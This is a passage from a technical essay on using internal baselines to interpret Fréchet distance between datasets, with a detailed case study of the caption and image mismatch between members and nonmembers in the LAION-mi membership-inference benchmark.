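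The eigenvalues also explain why one dataset's baseline doesn't apply to another, even with the same encoder and sample size. A varied dataset spreads its variance over more directions than a narrow one, and usually has more variance in total. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) reports a similar result for image generators, where FID rose linearly with 1/*n* but the slope varied significantly between generators.

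### Why the baseline has to be measured

The formula helps explain the baseline and gives a rough estimate before any embeddings exist. It is a poor substitute for computing FD between two actual samples, because its assumptions don't hold for real embeddings.

This approximation keeps only the leading term in 1/*n*, so it works only when *n* is far larger than *d*. With 100 items and 768 equally strong directions, for instance, it gives a covariance term of 3.8 times the total variance *T*, but that term can't exceed the combined variance of the two samples, which is 2*T* on average. The dialogue-system comparisons by Xiang and colleagues fall in this range. *Random Matrix-Improved Estimation of the Wasserstein Distance between two Centered Gaussian Distributions* (2019) proposes a corrected estimator for dimensions and sample sizes of the same order.

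Even at 20 items per dimension, the leading term can be off by more than the random spread of the estimate. Chen and colleagues compared samples of 100,000 items in 5,000 dimensions with a known Gaussian at a true distance of 5. The plug-in estimate averaged 37.86 over 50 trials, with a standard deviation of 0.014. Nearly all of the 32.86 excess was finite-sample bias. The leading term predicts an error of 32.65 for this set-up, which is close, but too low by 0.21, or about 15 standard deviations.

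The 512-dimensional example has nearly the same ratio of dimensions to items, but its value of 13.2 is more accurate than this result suggests. This is because the next term in the expansion almost cancels for two samples of equal size from one Gaussian with equal eigenvalues. The term may not cancel for real data, and there are also two larger problems with real data.

Embeddings aren't Gaussian, and this can raise the baseline. Inception features, with their many exact zeros, are an obvious case, but a milder departure is enough. Suppose embeddings are Gaussian in direction but vary in length, so that half have a squared length of 0.5 times the average and the other half 1.5 times. The mean and covariance matrix stay the same, but the products averaged to estimate the covariance vary more because the long vectors dominate them. This raises the variance of the error in nearly every cell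 by a quarter. In the 512-dimensional example, the covariance part of the baseline rises from 13.1 to about 16.4, an increase of more than sixty times the standard deviation of 0.05.

The other problem is that the true eigenvalues are unknown. Sample eigenvalues are more spread out than the true ones, with the largest too large and the smallest too small. In the 512-dimensional example, they would range from about 0.6 to 1.5, although every true value is 1. An uneven spread lowers the formula's result, so using the sample eigenvalues would give a baseline about 0.3 too low, again several times the standard deviation.

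Computing FD between two disjoint random samples of the same dataset doesn't require assuming a shape for the data or knowing the eigenvalues, and the result includes whatever the leading term leaves out.

### Reading a cross-set distance

To interpret the FD between two datasets, one needs to know what identical distributions would score at the same sample size and with the same encoder. Suppose the FD is 14, computed on 512-dimensional embeddings like those in the example. With 10,000 items per sample, identical distributions would score 13.2, so nearly all of the 14 is sampling error. With 100,000 items per sample, they would score 1.3, so most of the 14 is a real difference. If the variance lay in only 32 of the directions, 14 would be a large gap even with 10,000 items per sample.

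*The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models* (2023) tests whether the training and test sets of SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, follow the same distribution, as researchers routinely assume. The paper computes FID between random subsets of the two sets. As a baseline, it also computes FID between non-overlapping subsets of the training set, of the same size, and it repeats the procedure with five random seeds. The distance between training and test images was significantly higher than the distance within the training set. Both comparisons used the same encoder and the same number of images, so sample size can't explain the gap.

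## What did an internal baseline show, and miss, in the LAION-mi dataset?

LAION-mi contains about 40,000 captioned images that the image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on, and about as many that it wasn't. Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models*, built it to test membership inference attacks, which try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular item. Such a test is fair only if the two sets differ in nothing except membership. To check this, they made the same kind of comparison as the SVHN paper.

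### Why the sets have to match

Copyright disputes are one reason to want such attacks. Getty Images has sued Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, alleging that it copied millions of Getty's pictures, and a reliable attack would let an outsider test a claim like that.

Training on an image tends to lower a model's error on that image. A simple attack therefore adds noise to a picture, measures how well the model removes it, and classifies the picture as a member of the training set if the error is below some threshold. To find out how often the attack is right, researchers need pictures they already know to be members or nonmembers. They usually take the nonmembers from the model's test set, but Stable Diffusion doesn't have one. It trained on more than two billion images with English captions from LAION-5B, a collection of links to pictures on the web, and nobody held any back.

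Pictures from elsewhere may differ from the training images in subject, style or captions, and an attack can respond to those differences instead of to membership. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, demonstrated this on models that answer questions about images. They took two groups of pictures from different sources, all of which the models had trained on, and tested whether existing attacks could tell the groups apart. On the model LLaVA-1.5, one attack reached an AUC of 84.8%, although the groups did not differ in membership. (The AUC is the chance that the attack gives a random member a higher score than a random nonmember, so guessing gives 50%.) The same attack had scored only 66.6% and 71.8% on two benchmarks where the groups did differ in membership.

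Other attacks in the same experiment scored far below 50%, because the difference between the groups happened to make non-members look more like members to those attacks. A mismatch can therefore make an attack look either better or worse than it is.

### How translated captions created a mismatch

Dubiński and colleagues took their nonmembers from the part of LAION-5B with non-English captions. Stable Diffusion 1.4 hadn't trained on this part, and LAION had already published a version with the captions machine-translated into English.

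Some of these pictures also occur in the English part, so a supposed nonmember could be a member. For each of 160,000 candidates, the researchers looked up the most similar pictures in the English part and rejected the candidate if the closest one was within a distance of 0.5 on CLIP's image embeddings. This left 42,500 candidates. They checked 300 of these at random and found no duplicates, which suggests that fewer than 1% of the 42,500 are duplicates.

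The captions were a harder problem. Those of the members came straight from the web, while those of the nonmembers were the output of a translation model, M2M100. Dubiński and colleagues expected the two kinds of text to have different CLIP embeddings, and they ran three checks:

- They computed an "internal" FID between two random samples of 10,000 from the same set, and a "comparative" FID between 10,000 members and 10,000 nonmembers. If the difference between the two was significant, they would assume a mismatch.
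- They projected the embeddings onto two principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, and looked at whether the two clouds overlapped.
- They trained a classifier to tell the members' caption embeddings from the nonmembers'. If the sets matched, it should be right about half the time.

All three checks found a mismatch. The classifier, a simple logistic regression, was right 90% of the time.

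The researchers then filtered the members, since they had 600 million of those to choose from. The procedure had three rounds:

1. Train a classifier to separate the nonmembers from an equally large random sample of members. Then draw more members from the full pool and keep only those that it mistakes for nonmembers, until there are as many as there are nonmembers.
2. Train a second classifier on this new set of members and the nonmembers. Draw from the pool again and keep only members that fool both classifiers.
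3. Do the same with a third classifier.

The filter kept 40,000 of about 5 million members, roughly one in a hundred, because their captions resemble machine translations in CLIP's embedding space. These members are real training images, but they may not be typical.

### What the baseline showed

Dubiński and colleagues report these distances, using CLIP's text embeddings for the captions and Inception features for the images:

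| Comparison (10,000 items per sample) | Captions | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Within random members | 9.84 | 7.00 |
| Within filtered members | 9.77 | 7.06 |
| Within nonmembers | 9.73 | 7.01 |
| Random members against nonmembers | 66.43 | 13.90 |
| Filtered members against nonmembers | 13.54 | 8.87 |

The internal baselines in each column are so close together that it hardly matters which one we use. Averaging those of the two sets in each comparison gives a caption excess of about 56.6 before filtering and 3.8 afterwards. The baseline ratio falls from 6.8 to 1.4. (Whether to subtract the baseline or divide by it makes no difference to the conclusion here.)

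Nearly three quarters of the 13.54 distance would remain even if the sets matched perfectly. The filter removed 80% of the original gap measured by raw distance, but 93% measured by the excess over the baseline.

The image sets also became more similar, although the filter used only captions. Their excess fell from 6.9 to 1.8 and their ratio from 2.0 to 1.3. Dubiński and colleagues suspect that aligning the captions also brought the images closer because captions describe their images.

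### Were the filtered sets "indistinguishable"?

In Dubiński and colleagues' table, the comparative distance after filtering is still 3.8 above the baseline for captions and 1.8 above it for images. These gaps make it hard to accept their conclusion that the two sets have "the same, indistinguishable underlying distribution".

They report a single value for each comparison, with no spread over repeated splits, so we can't calculate exactly how unusual these gaps would be if the sets matched. They did repeat their attacks on 100 random subsets, after finding that some splits gave results almost ten times better than others.

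Still, the gaps are probably real. The three internal values for captions come from different sets but lie within 0.11 of each other, and the caption excess is more than thirty times that range. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Bińkowski and colleagues, FID between samples of 10,000 images had a standard deviation below 0.5. If the standard deviation here were as large as 0.5, the caption excess would still be more than seven standard deviations, and the image excess more than three.

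The researchers seem to have compared the filtered distance with the wrong number. Their stated rule was to compare it with the internal FID, but as evidence that the filter worked, they say that the comparative FID fell significantly from its unfiltered value. This shows that the filter reduced the mismatch, but not whether it removed it. They also call the image distance before filtering, 13.90, "low" and take it as confirmation that the images had matched all along, although it is twice the internal baseline.

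The search for duplicates may have caused part of the image difference. It removed nonmembers that closely resembled any picture in the English part, including many that weren't duplicates. At distances between 0.4 and 0.5, only about 8% were duplicates. The members didn't go through the same search, so those that closely resembled other pictures could remain.

The classifier's accuracy after filtering was "almost random", which is consistent with a remaining FID gap. Logistic regression separates two sets with a flat boundary, so it relies mainly on differences between their means. FD also measures differences in covariance, so it can stay well above its baseline while the classifier is at 50%.

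A real difference can be too small to matter. The table's only point of comparison is the unfiltered data, where an excess of 56.6 went with 90% accuracy, and 3.8 is small next to that. I would describe the filtered captions as much closer than before, but still different. We can't tell from FID whether an attack could exploit the remaining difference.

### A blind attack on the captions

The usual score for these attacks is the share of members they catch when the threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of nonmembers. Random guessing would catch 1% of members. On LAION-mi, the best attack that Dubiński and colleagues tried caught 2.51%, with a standard deviation of 0.73 over the random subsets. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 633 Pokémon pictures, one attack caught 99.5% of them, because the model had overfitted to the small set. They concluded that membership inference on large image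 generators remains very difficult, and that easy test set-ups had hidden this.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, caught 8.9% of the members at the same rate of false alarms without using Stable Diffusion, by looking only at the characters in the captions. On 80% of the data, they listed every sequence of up to five characters and ranked the sequences by how much more often they occurred in members' captions than in nonmembers'. They selected sequences in that order until the false alarms reached 1%. They then called an image in the remaining data a member if its caption contained any of the selected sequences.

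This works because some individual characters are much more common in members' captions than in nonmembers'. The most informative one occurs in 0.60% of members' captions, and the non-breaking space, which looks like an ordinary space but has a different code, occurs in 0.30%. Both are practically absent from nonmembers' captions. Two Cyrillic letters that look like a Latin "o" and "T" are also several times more common in members' captions.

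Das and colleagues trace these differences to the translation. LAION selected the members' captions for being mainly English, which allows an occasional foreign letter. M2M100 rarely produces such letters when it translates into English, and its output vocabulary doesn't include the non-breaking space. The filter selected members whose captions resembled translations overall, but it didn't remove these differences.

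They ran similar blind attacks on seven other membership datasets and beat the best published attack on each. They argue that such evaluations cannot show whether a model leaks its training data, since an attack that scores above chance may only be detecting a difference between the sets.

For LAION-mi, this objection weakens later claims of success more than the original finding of failure. Attacks with full access to the model did worse than a list of odd characters, so they evidently weren't exploiting the captions very well. But the finding of failure is also open to some doubt, because a mismatch can lower an attack's score too, as the experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows.

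### Why the distance missed the rare characters

A blind attack needs to identify only a few members with near certainty. FD depends on averages over all the items, so a feature found in a few captions in a thousand hardly affects it unless it moves their embeddings very far. Das and colleagues call this problem "distinguishable tails", meaning that two distributions that look similar on average can still be easy to tell apart by their unusual items.

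In the earlier example with 512 dimensions, the baseline was 13.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05. Suppose that 0.3% of members' captions contain a non-breaking space, no nonmembers' captions do, and the character moves an embedding in a fixed direction by a tenth of its typical distance from the centre. The true FD then rises by about 0.0001, which is about 1/500 of the baseline's standard deviation.

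If all the sequences in the blind attack have this effect, in the same direction, on 8.9% of members and 1% of nonmembers, FD rises by about 0.06, roughly one standard deviation of the baseline. The rare characters could therefore go unnoticed in such a comparison, and they probably explain very little of the remaining 3.8.

Some of these characters may not reach CLIP's encoder. A tokenizer first splits each caption into units, and CLIP's usual tokenizer should replace a non-breaking space with an ordinary one but keep Cyrillic letters as separate units. Neither paper tests this, but an easy test would be to replace the characters with their ordinary equivalents and see whether the embeddings change.

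The check was also circular, because Dubiński and colleagues used CLIP's caption embeddings both to choose the members and to judge the result. The filter kept only members that three classifiers had misclassified, so a new classifier of the same kind was bound to do poorly. Its failure shows that the filter worked as designed, but gives little evidence about differences that those embeddings don't represent. The image distances are a more independent check, because the filter never used Inception features. The excess fell less on that measure, by 73% compared with 93% for the captions.

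### Images alone, and images with their captions

A different blind test gave LAION-mi a much better result. In *FiMMIA*, Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2025) extended the approach of Das and colleagues to images by training a small classifier on simple features such as colour histograms, texture patterns and counts of recurring local details. On three image benchmarks built from Flickr photographs, the classifier separated members from nonmembers with an AUC of about 99%. On LAION-mi, it identified only 1.11% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate, barely more than guessing. They describe the dataset as "mostly unaffected" by distribution shift.

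This doesn't contradict the caption attack, because the FiMMIA test of LAION-mi used only the images. It also doesn't rule out the image difference in the FID table, because Inception features capture a picture's content in far more detail than a colour histogram does, and Emelyanov and colleagues deliberately avoided deep networks for their features. A blind classifier built on a modern image encoder would be a stricter test of the images.

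Members and nonmembers could differ in how well the captions fit the images, even if the two sets had matching images and matching captions overall. In *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to measure the similarity between each LAION-mi image and its caption. The average similarity was 0.270 for members and 0.241 for nonmembers, perhaps because translation makes captions less accurate. The similarity score alone separates the two sets with an AUC of 0.668.

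The FID table could not have shown this difference, because it compares captions and images separately. Shuffling the captions within each set would pair them with the wrong images without changing any distance in the table.

Cha and colleagues corrected the difference by sorting the pairs into 20 bands of similarity and keeping equal numbers of members and nonmembers in each. The AUC of the similarity score fell to 0.503. When they reran SD-MIA, a published attack, its AUC fell from 0.611 to 0.571, so about a third of its apparent advantage over guessing had come from the mismatch. SD-MIA also partly separated the nonmembers they kept from those they discarded, with an AUC of 0.635, although Stable Diffusion had trained on neither group.

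### How researchers use the dataset now

Das and colleagues recommend avoiding the matching problem by using models trained on a random subset of a larger pool, as in the DataComp benchmark. The rest of the pool then supplies nonmembers from the same distribution. If the developers filtered their training data, the nonmembers need the same filtering.

LAION-mi nevertheless remains in use. In *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced SD-MIA and tested it on LAION-mi, which they describe as having identical distributions of members and nonmembers. To support this, they repeated two of the original checks on CLIP embeddings: a plot of principal components and a logistic regression. The classifier was right 53.3% of the time, and they concluded that the benchmark is effectively unbiased. However, these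 checks can miss the same differences as before. This matters particularly for SD-MIA because differences between captions can directly affect its score. The method rewrites an image's caption, generates new pictures from the result and compares them with the original.

Cha and colleagues went further by matching the pairs on similarity, but they didn't test for the rare characters. Neither paper cites Das and colleagues or compares its attack with a blind one.

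Both papers report the share of members caught at a 5% false-alarm rate. The blind caption attack can reach that rate by also flagging about 4% of the remaining images at random, and it would then catch about 12.6% of members. Qi and colleagues report between 13.7% and 16.7% for SD-MIA on three early versions of Stable Diffusion. Cha and colleagues report 11.2% for SD-MIA and 10.1% for their own method on their matched subset. The blind attack might do better or worse on that subset, but until someone runs it there, scores of this size are weak evidence that an attack has detected membership.

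## How should an internal baseline be built, and should one subtract it or divide by it?

A baseline is useful only if it has the same sampling error as the cross-set distance. Anything that changes the error in only one of them will look like a difference between the datasets or hide a real one. In the LAION-mi check, Dubiński and colleagues got the basic design right by using equal sample sizes and a baseline for each set, but they reported only one value per distance.

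For two datasets A and B, the full procedure is:

1. Remove duplicates and group the items that belong together, such as texts by one author or images of one patient.
2. Put every item through the same preprocessing and the same version of the encoder.
3. Choose one sample size *n*, no larger than half of the smaller dataset.
4. Draw two disjoint samples of *n* items from A, keeping each group on one side, and compute FD. Do the same for B.
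5. Draw *n* items from A and *n* from B in the same way, and compute FD between them.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 with new random draws, and record the average and spread of all three distances.

The average of the two internal baselines estimates what the cross-set distance would be if A and B came from the same distribution.

### Matching the sample sizes

Using all the data for the main comparison can make the baseline larger than the cross-set distance, because the baseline comes from smaller sets and so has more sampling error. In the earlier example with 512 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each, suppose that A and B have 10,000 items each and a true distance of 5. Comparing the full datasets gives about 18.2, of which 13.2 is sampling error. Splitting A into halves of 5,000 items gives a baseline of about 26.5. This is more than 8 above the cross-set distance, even though A and B differ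 and the two halves come from the same dataset.

Using 5,000 items per side for the cross-set comparison too fixes this. The distance is then about 31.5, which is 5 above the baseline. Each comparison leaves out half of the data, but the repeated draws use different halves.

Unequal samples cause a similar error. If B had 50,000 items and the researcher compared them all with 10,000 from A, the sampling error would be about 7.9 and the cross-set distance about 12.9. A baseline from two samples of 10,000 would be 13.2, so the difference would disappear again.

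The two samples can differ in size, as long as the baseline uses the same pair of sizes. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compare 50,000 generated images with the whole ImageNet training set. Their baseline is the distance between 50,000 real validation images and the same training set.

### Keeping the samples separate

Two samples of 10,000 drawn independently from a dataset of 20,000 will share about half their items. Shared items add nothing to the difference between the samples, so the baseline in the example falls from 13.2 to 6.6. Two matching datasets with no items in common would still be 13.2 apart, twice this baseline.

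Duplicates also make the baseline too low. *PanoDiff-SR* (2025), a study of synthetic dental X-rays, lists 7,243 files in its training corpus but only 5,653 distinct X-rays, partly because one source dataset was included twice. A random split of these files would put copies of many X-rays on both sides.

Items that are merely related cause the same problem. Suppose two samples each contain 10,000 photographs, five of each of 2,000 patients, and half of the variance in every direction lies between patients. If the samples share no patients, the FD between them will average about 26, even though they come from the same distribution. If we instead pool all the photographs and split them at random, ignoring the patients, most patients will have pictures in both halves. Their individual features will then partly cancel out, and the baseline will be only 13.2. Two hospitals with the same kind of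 patients would therefore seem to differ when judged by this baseline.

The solution is to split by patient. *REALIS* (2026), a dataset for testing detectors of AI-generated images, splits its training and test data on the same principle. Each real image has three or four generated counterparts with nearly the same content, so *REALIS* keeps the image and its counterparts in the same split.

The right grouping depends on how the datasets differ. If A and B contain different authors, the two halves of A should also contain different authors. Splitting by group can leave few independent units even in a large dataset. For example, 25,000 images from 100 slides give at most 50 slides per half.

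### A baseline for each dataset, from many splits

The more varied dataset usually has the higher baseline, so one dataset's baseline can't be used for both. Suppose A has a variance of 1 in each of the 512 directions, B has a variance of 0.9, and their means are equal. The true distance is 1.35. With 10,000 items per sample, A's baseline is 13.2, B's is 11.9 and the cross-set distance is 13.9. Subtracting only A's baseline gives 0.7, about half the true distance, and subtracting only B's gives 2.0. Subtracting their average gives 1.3.

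Random variation in a single split can obscure differences this small. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the upper limit in the CIFAR-10 experiment, a single cross-set distance could easily be 13.4 or 14.4 instead of 13.9. Averaging 25 draws would reduce the uncertainty to roughly 0.1, or somewhat more because the draws share some items. One also needs the spread across draws to decide how large a gap counts as evidence.

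### Preprocessing

An internal baseline can't show that A and B were preprocessed differently. If different programs resized A's and B's images, both baselines would look normal, and the difference in resizing would appear in the excess as if it were a difference in content.

This effect can be large. *medigan* (2022), a library of generators for medical images, reports distances with and without rescaling the pixel values. For one set of synthetic breast images, rescaling raised the FID to real images from 91.09 to 137.75, but raised the baseline between real images only from 32.06 to 37.56. *PanoDiff-SR* avoids one such problem by cropping the same fixed margins from every X-ray it compares.

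### The case for dividing

*HistoFID* gives the most detailed argument for dividing by the baseline. It compares two collections of tiles, small squares cut from scanned tissue slides. One is an in-house archive of about 500,000 tiles from 2,119 breast-tissue slides, and the other comes from 100 slides in TCGA-BRCA, a public breast cancer collection. Six encoders process the tiles, and each comparison uses 25,000 tiles per side. Each encoder's baseline is the distance between two disjoint halves of the in-house reference tiles.

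In the table, the baselines and ratios are those that *HistoFID* reports, and the last two columns follow from them.

| Encoder | Internal baseline | Baseline ratio, in-house against TCGA | Cross-set distance | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 5.9 | 16.6 | 98 | 92 |
| Inception-v3 | 8.5 | 16.3 | 139 | 130 |
| CONCH | 14.7 | 17.4 | 256 | 241 |
| UNI2-h | 35.9 | 7.8 | 280 | 244 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 123.7 | 7.3 | 903 | 779 |
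| Virchow2 | 175.2 | 7.6 | 1,332 | 1,156 |

*HistoFID* measures how much the values differ between encoders, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the six values divided by their mean). Dividing by the baseline reduced the coefficient from 0.99 to 0.42 for comparisons between the two cohorts, and from 1.19 to 0.13 within the in-house cohort. Subtracting the baseline removed only 2–3% of the variation.

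The difference comes from the scale of the embeddings, which multiplies the cross-set distance and the baseline by the same factor. This factor cancels in the ratio but stays in the excess. Virchow2's excess is more than twelve times Phikon-v2's, although its ratio is less than half as large.

The result within the cohort is weaker evidence than it looks, because both distances in that ratio compare samples from the same cohort, so it should be close to 1 for any encoder. The comparison between cohorts is a better test, and the encoders still form two groups, with ratios of 16–17 and 7–8.

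*HistoFID* concludes that the second group is less sensitive to differences between cohorts, and recommends the first for detecting changes in scanners or stains. This may be true, but a high baseline can also produce a low ratio. An encoder that spreads its variance over more directions has more sampling error for the same total variance, and dividing by the baseline doesn't cancel that effect.

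The study's design leaves some other doubts about the size of these ratios:

- *HistoFID* lists baselines only for the in-house cohort. The TCGA sample comes from just 100 slides and may contain much more sampling error.
- The in-house tiles were 512 pixels wide and the TCGA tiles 224. Resizing them to the same input could show an encoder different magnifications, which would add to the distance.
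- The paper describes the two halves used for the baseline as disjoint, but doesn't specify that they contain different slides. If they share slides, the baselines are too low and the ratios too high.

Several of the researchers work for Turocrates.ai, whose proprietary image codec the paper also tests and ranks first. This affiliation matters more for the codec results than for the baselines.

Other studies show that encoders can disagree much more, even after division. *medigan* proposed a ratio of this kind in 2022, but it divided the baseline by the distance, so that 1 means a perfect match. For one set of synthetic endoscopy images, the usual Inception-v3 gave a baseline of 43.31 and a distance of 63.99 to the real images. A version of the same network trained on radiology images gave a baseline of 0.11 and a distance of 7.32. Dividing each distance by its baseline instead gives ratios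 of about 1.5 and 67.

Yang and colleagues divide by the distance for real validation images because raw values from different encoders can differ by orders of magnitude. *AdvFD* (2026) uses the same method, and its divisors for six encoders range from 0.04 to 56.87, a factor of about 1,400. Dividing removes the units, but the encoders still respond to different features of the images, so one generator that Yang and colleagues tested scored anywhere from 1.93 to 31.03 depending on the encoder.

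### What happens to the ratio as samples grow

The baseline shrinks as *n* grows, but a real difference doesn't. In the 512-dimensional example with a true distance of 5, the expected values are:

| Items per sample | Internal baseline | Cross-set distance | Excess | Baseline ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 26.5 | 31.5 | 5 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 13.2 | 18.2 | 5 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 5 | 4.8 |
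| 1,000,000 | 0.13 | 5.13 | 5 | 39 |

If the true distance is *D* and the baseline is *c*/*n*, the ratio is 1 + *nD*/*c*, so it depends on the sample size *n* as well as on the datasets. The same true distance can give a ratio of 1.2 with a small sample and 39 with a large one.

This also applies to the *HistoFID* ratios. If the baselines consist entirely of sampling error, using 100,000 tiles per side instead of 25,000 would raise the ratios from 16–17 to about 62–67 in the first group, and from 7–8 to about 26–28 in the second. The order of the encoders would stay the same, but the cohorts would differ by 16 times the baseline only with 25,000 tiles per side.

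Yang and colleagues interpret a ratio of 2 as meaning that a generator's output is perceptually twice as far from the training data as real validation images are. That reading is doubtful even with unlimited data, because FD is a squared distance, so a ratio of 2 would mean about 1.4 times as far in the embedding space. With finite samples, both numbers also include sampling error, so the ratio understates the difference.

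Ratios become unstable when the baseline is close to zero. For a set of brain scans, *medigan* reports a baseline of 0.02 and a real-to-synthetic distance of 1.45. The baseline may have been rounded from any value between 0.015 and 0.025, so the ratio could be anywhere from 58 to 97. Subtracting the baseline gives about 1.43 across that whole range.

A ratio can also fall below 1. After Yang and colleagues trained a generator directly to reduce its FID, its ratio was 0.48, because its images matched the training set's mean and covariance more closely than real validation images did. Neither of two independently collected datasets has been optimized to match the other, so a ratio well below 1 between them suggests that they share items or that the baseline used smaller samples.

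### When to report the excess, the ratio or both

For two datasets and one encoder, the excess is the better summary. It estimates the true distance, so studies with different sample sizes can compare their results if they use the same encoder and preprocessing. When two datasets match, the excess will sometimes be slightly negative. Researchers should keep these negative values, because replacing them with zero would raise the average.

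The ratio is useful for comparing encoders at a single sample size, or for readers who don't know an encoder's scale. A study with several encoders should report both the ratio and the difference. Every study should also report the cross-set distance, the two baselines, *n* and the exact encoder, so that readers can calculate either summary themselves.

Dividing the excess by the total variance of the embeddings, averaged over the two datasets, gives a number that does not depend on the sample size or the scale of the embeddings. In the example, this number is 5/512, or about 0.01, in every row of the table. It still depends on the encoder, because another encoder may give more weight to the features that differ.

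### A second baseline from a known difference

Neither the excess nor the ratio shows whether a difference matters. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, point out that with enough data, a test for any difference will find one. Researchers often want to know whether two datasets are close enough for a particular purpose.

A second baseline can help with this. It is the distance between two datasets that are known to differ by an acceptable amount, measured with the same encoder, preprocessing and sample size. For a news corpus, these might be two consecutive years of the same newspaper. The cross-set distance then has a place on a scale between the two baselines:

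$$\frac{\text{cross-set distance}-\text{internal baseline}}{\text{second baseline}-\text{internal baseline}}.$$

Suppose the true distance of the acceptable pair is 20 in the 512-dimensional example. With 10,000 items per sample, the second baseline is about 33.2, and the result is (18.2 − 13.2)/(33.2 − 13.2) = 0.25. With 100,000 items it is still 0.25. Subtraction removes the sampling error, and division removes the scale. (If the datasets vary by different amounts, each subtraction needs the average baseline of the pair it belongs to.)

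In *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling*, Thalhammer, Ogórek and colleagues (2026) judged synthetic chest scans against a second baseline, the FID between two real collections. One collection came from many institutions and the other from Stanford. With 38,000 image slices from each, the FID was 0.009. Synthetic slices modelled on the first collection had an FID of 0.055 to that collection, and those modelled on the second had an FID of 0.076 to theirs, so both synthetic sets were further from their source than the two real collections were from each other.

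The synthetic slices could still be useful. Thalhammer and colleagues trained classifiers to detect blood clots in the lungs and tested them on real scans. For the first collection, training on synthetic slices gave an AUC of 0.862, compared with 0.872 for real ones. For the second collection, the drop was larger, from 0.928 with real slices to 0.872 with synthetic ones. A distance above the second baseline shows that a difference is larger than a familiar one, but it doesn't measure how much harm the difference does.

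The choice of datasets for the second baseline can change the conclusion. *MedForj* (2025) evaluates synthetic brain scans using real ones from 38 public datasets. The FID between its training scans and test scans of other people from the same datasets was 0.09. Two completely withheld datasets had an FID of 9.66 from the training scans and 9.93 from the test scans. *MedForj* takes about 9.9 as an acceptable distance between real datasets. One of its best methods scored 13.27, about 1.3 times this second baseline but about 150 times the 0.09 between scans from the same datasets.

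The withheld datasets were an Australian study of ageing and Alzheimer's disease in people aged 60 or over, and a Polish study of healthy adults aged 18 to 35. Both differ from the training data in more than scanner and location. A set of synthetic scans could have a very different mix of ages from the real ones and still be within 9.9 of them, so this is a generous standard.

A second baseline can also measure a difference that the comparison should detect. In *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images*, Wilming, Ozseker and colleagues (2026) add artificial lesions to scans of healthy brains. For their first generator, the FID was 27.87 between two batches of healthy scans and 41.75 between healthy scans and scans with lesions. The FID between the generated images and the scans with lesions was 41.69, so the generated images were almost as far from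 the target as untouched healthy scans were. With only the first baseline, 41.69 might have looked like a moderate gap. Wilming and colleagues note that the unchanged background dominates the distance because the lesions fill only a small part of each image.

The second generator works with images enlarged from 270 to 512 pixels. In that set-up, the distance between healthy scans and scans with lesions was only 5.84, although the sample sizes may also have differed. A second baseline measured in one set-up therefore transfers to others no better than an internal baseline does.

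Researchers should choose the acceptable difference before they see the cross-set distance. Otherwise they can always find a pair of datasets that lie further apart and call that distance acceptable. Liu and Gandy's tests, which use MMD and a related measure, need such a margin in advance. The tests assume that the distributions differ by at least the margin unless there is enough evidence in the data that they are closer. Liu and Gandy also show how to calculate the margin from the data, by taking the smallest one that gives the test a chosen power. A margin chosen this way reflects the difference the sample can resolve, which may be much larger or smaller than the difference a user could tolerate.

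## How large must the gap be to count as evidence?

In the 512-dimensional example with 10,000 items per sample, two samples from one distribution are 13.2 apart on average. If A and B are 13.3 apart, the extra 0.1 could come from a small real difference or from chance. A hypothesis test addresses this by estimating how often two samples from the same distribution would be at least 13.3 apart.

### The null hypothesis

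The null hypothesis is that both samples came from the same distribution. To test it, we need the null distribution, which describes how often each possible FD would occur if the hypothesis were true.

An internal baseline is one draw from roughly the distribution of distances expected under the null hypothesis, provided it has the same set-up as the cross-set comparison. The two halves of dataset A come from the same source, and under the null hypothesis dataset B comes from that source too.

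Comparing the cross-set distance with a single baseline does little to rule out chance, because if the null hypothesis is true, the cross-set distance will exceed that baseline half of the time. It will exceed all of 19 baselines only one time in 20, which meets the usual 5% standard. This calculation assumes that every comparison uses fresh items, which would take 390,000 items from A at 10,000 items per sample. Most researchers have to reuse items or estimate the null distribution another way.

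### What the limit laws predict

For Gaussian data with a fixed number of dimensions, Rippl and colleagues derive the limiting distribution of the estimated FD as *n* grows. This limit depends on whether the two underlying distributions are equal.

When the distributions are equal, *n* times the estimate settles to a quadratic form in Gaussian variables, which here means a weighted sum of squared normal variables. Rippl and colleagues consider an explicit description difficult in general, but the earlier derivation of the baseline supplies the weights. If λ₁ to λ_d are the variances along the principal axes, and every *Z* is an independent standard normal variable, then

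$$n\cdot\mathrm{FD}\;\to\;\sum_i 2\lambda_i Z_i^2+\sum_{i\le j}\frac{2\lambda_i\lambda_j}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}\,Z_{ij}^2 .$$

The first sum comes from errors in the means and the second from errors in the covariances. Real images seem to follow the 1/*n* pattern quite closely. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) reports an FID of 24.3 between samples of 2,000 real CIFAR images and 1.99 between samples of 25,000. Multiplying each FID by *n* gives 48,600 and 49,750.

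The formula also shows why no fixed baseline ratio can separate chance from a real difference. Suppose the embeddings have a total variance of 512 and each sample has 10,000 items. If all the variance lies in one direction, the average baseline is 0.15, but 5% of null distances exceed about 0.47, three times the average, and about one null comparison in five has a ratio above 1.5. If the variance is spread evenly over 512 directions, the average is 13.2 and 5% of null distances exceed 13.32, which is less than 1% higher, so a ratio of 1.5 would be overwhelming evidence of a difference.

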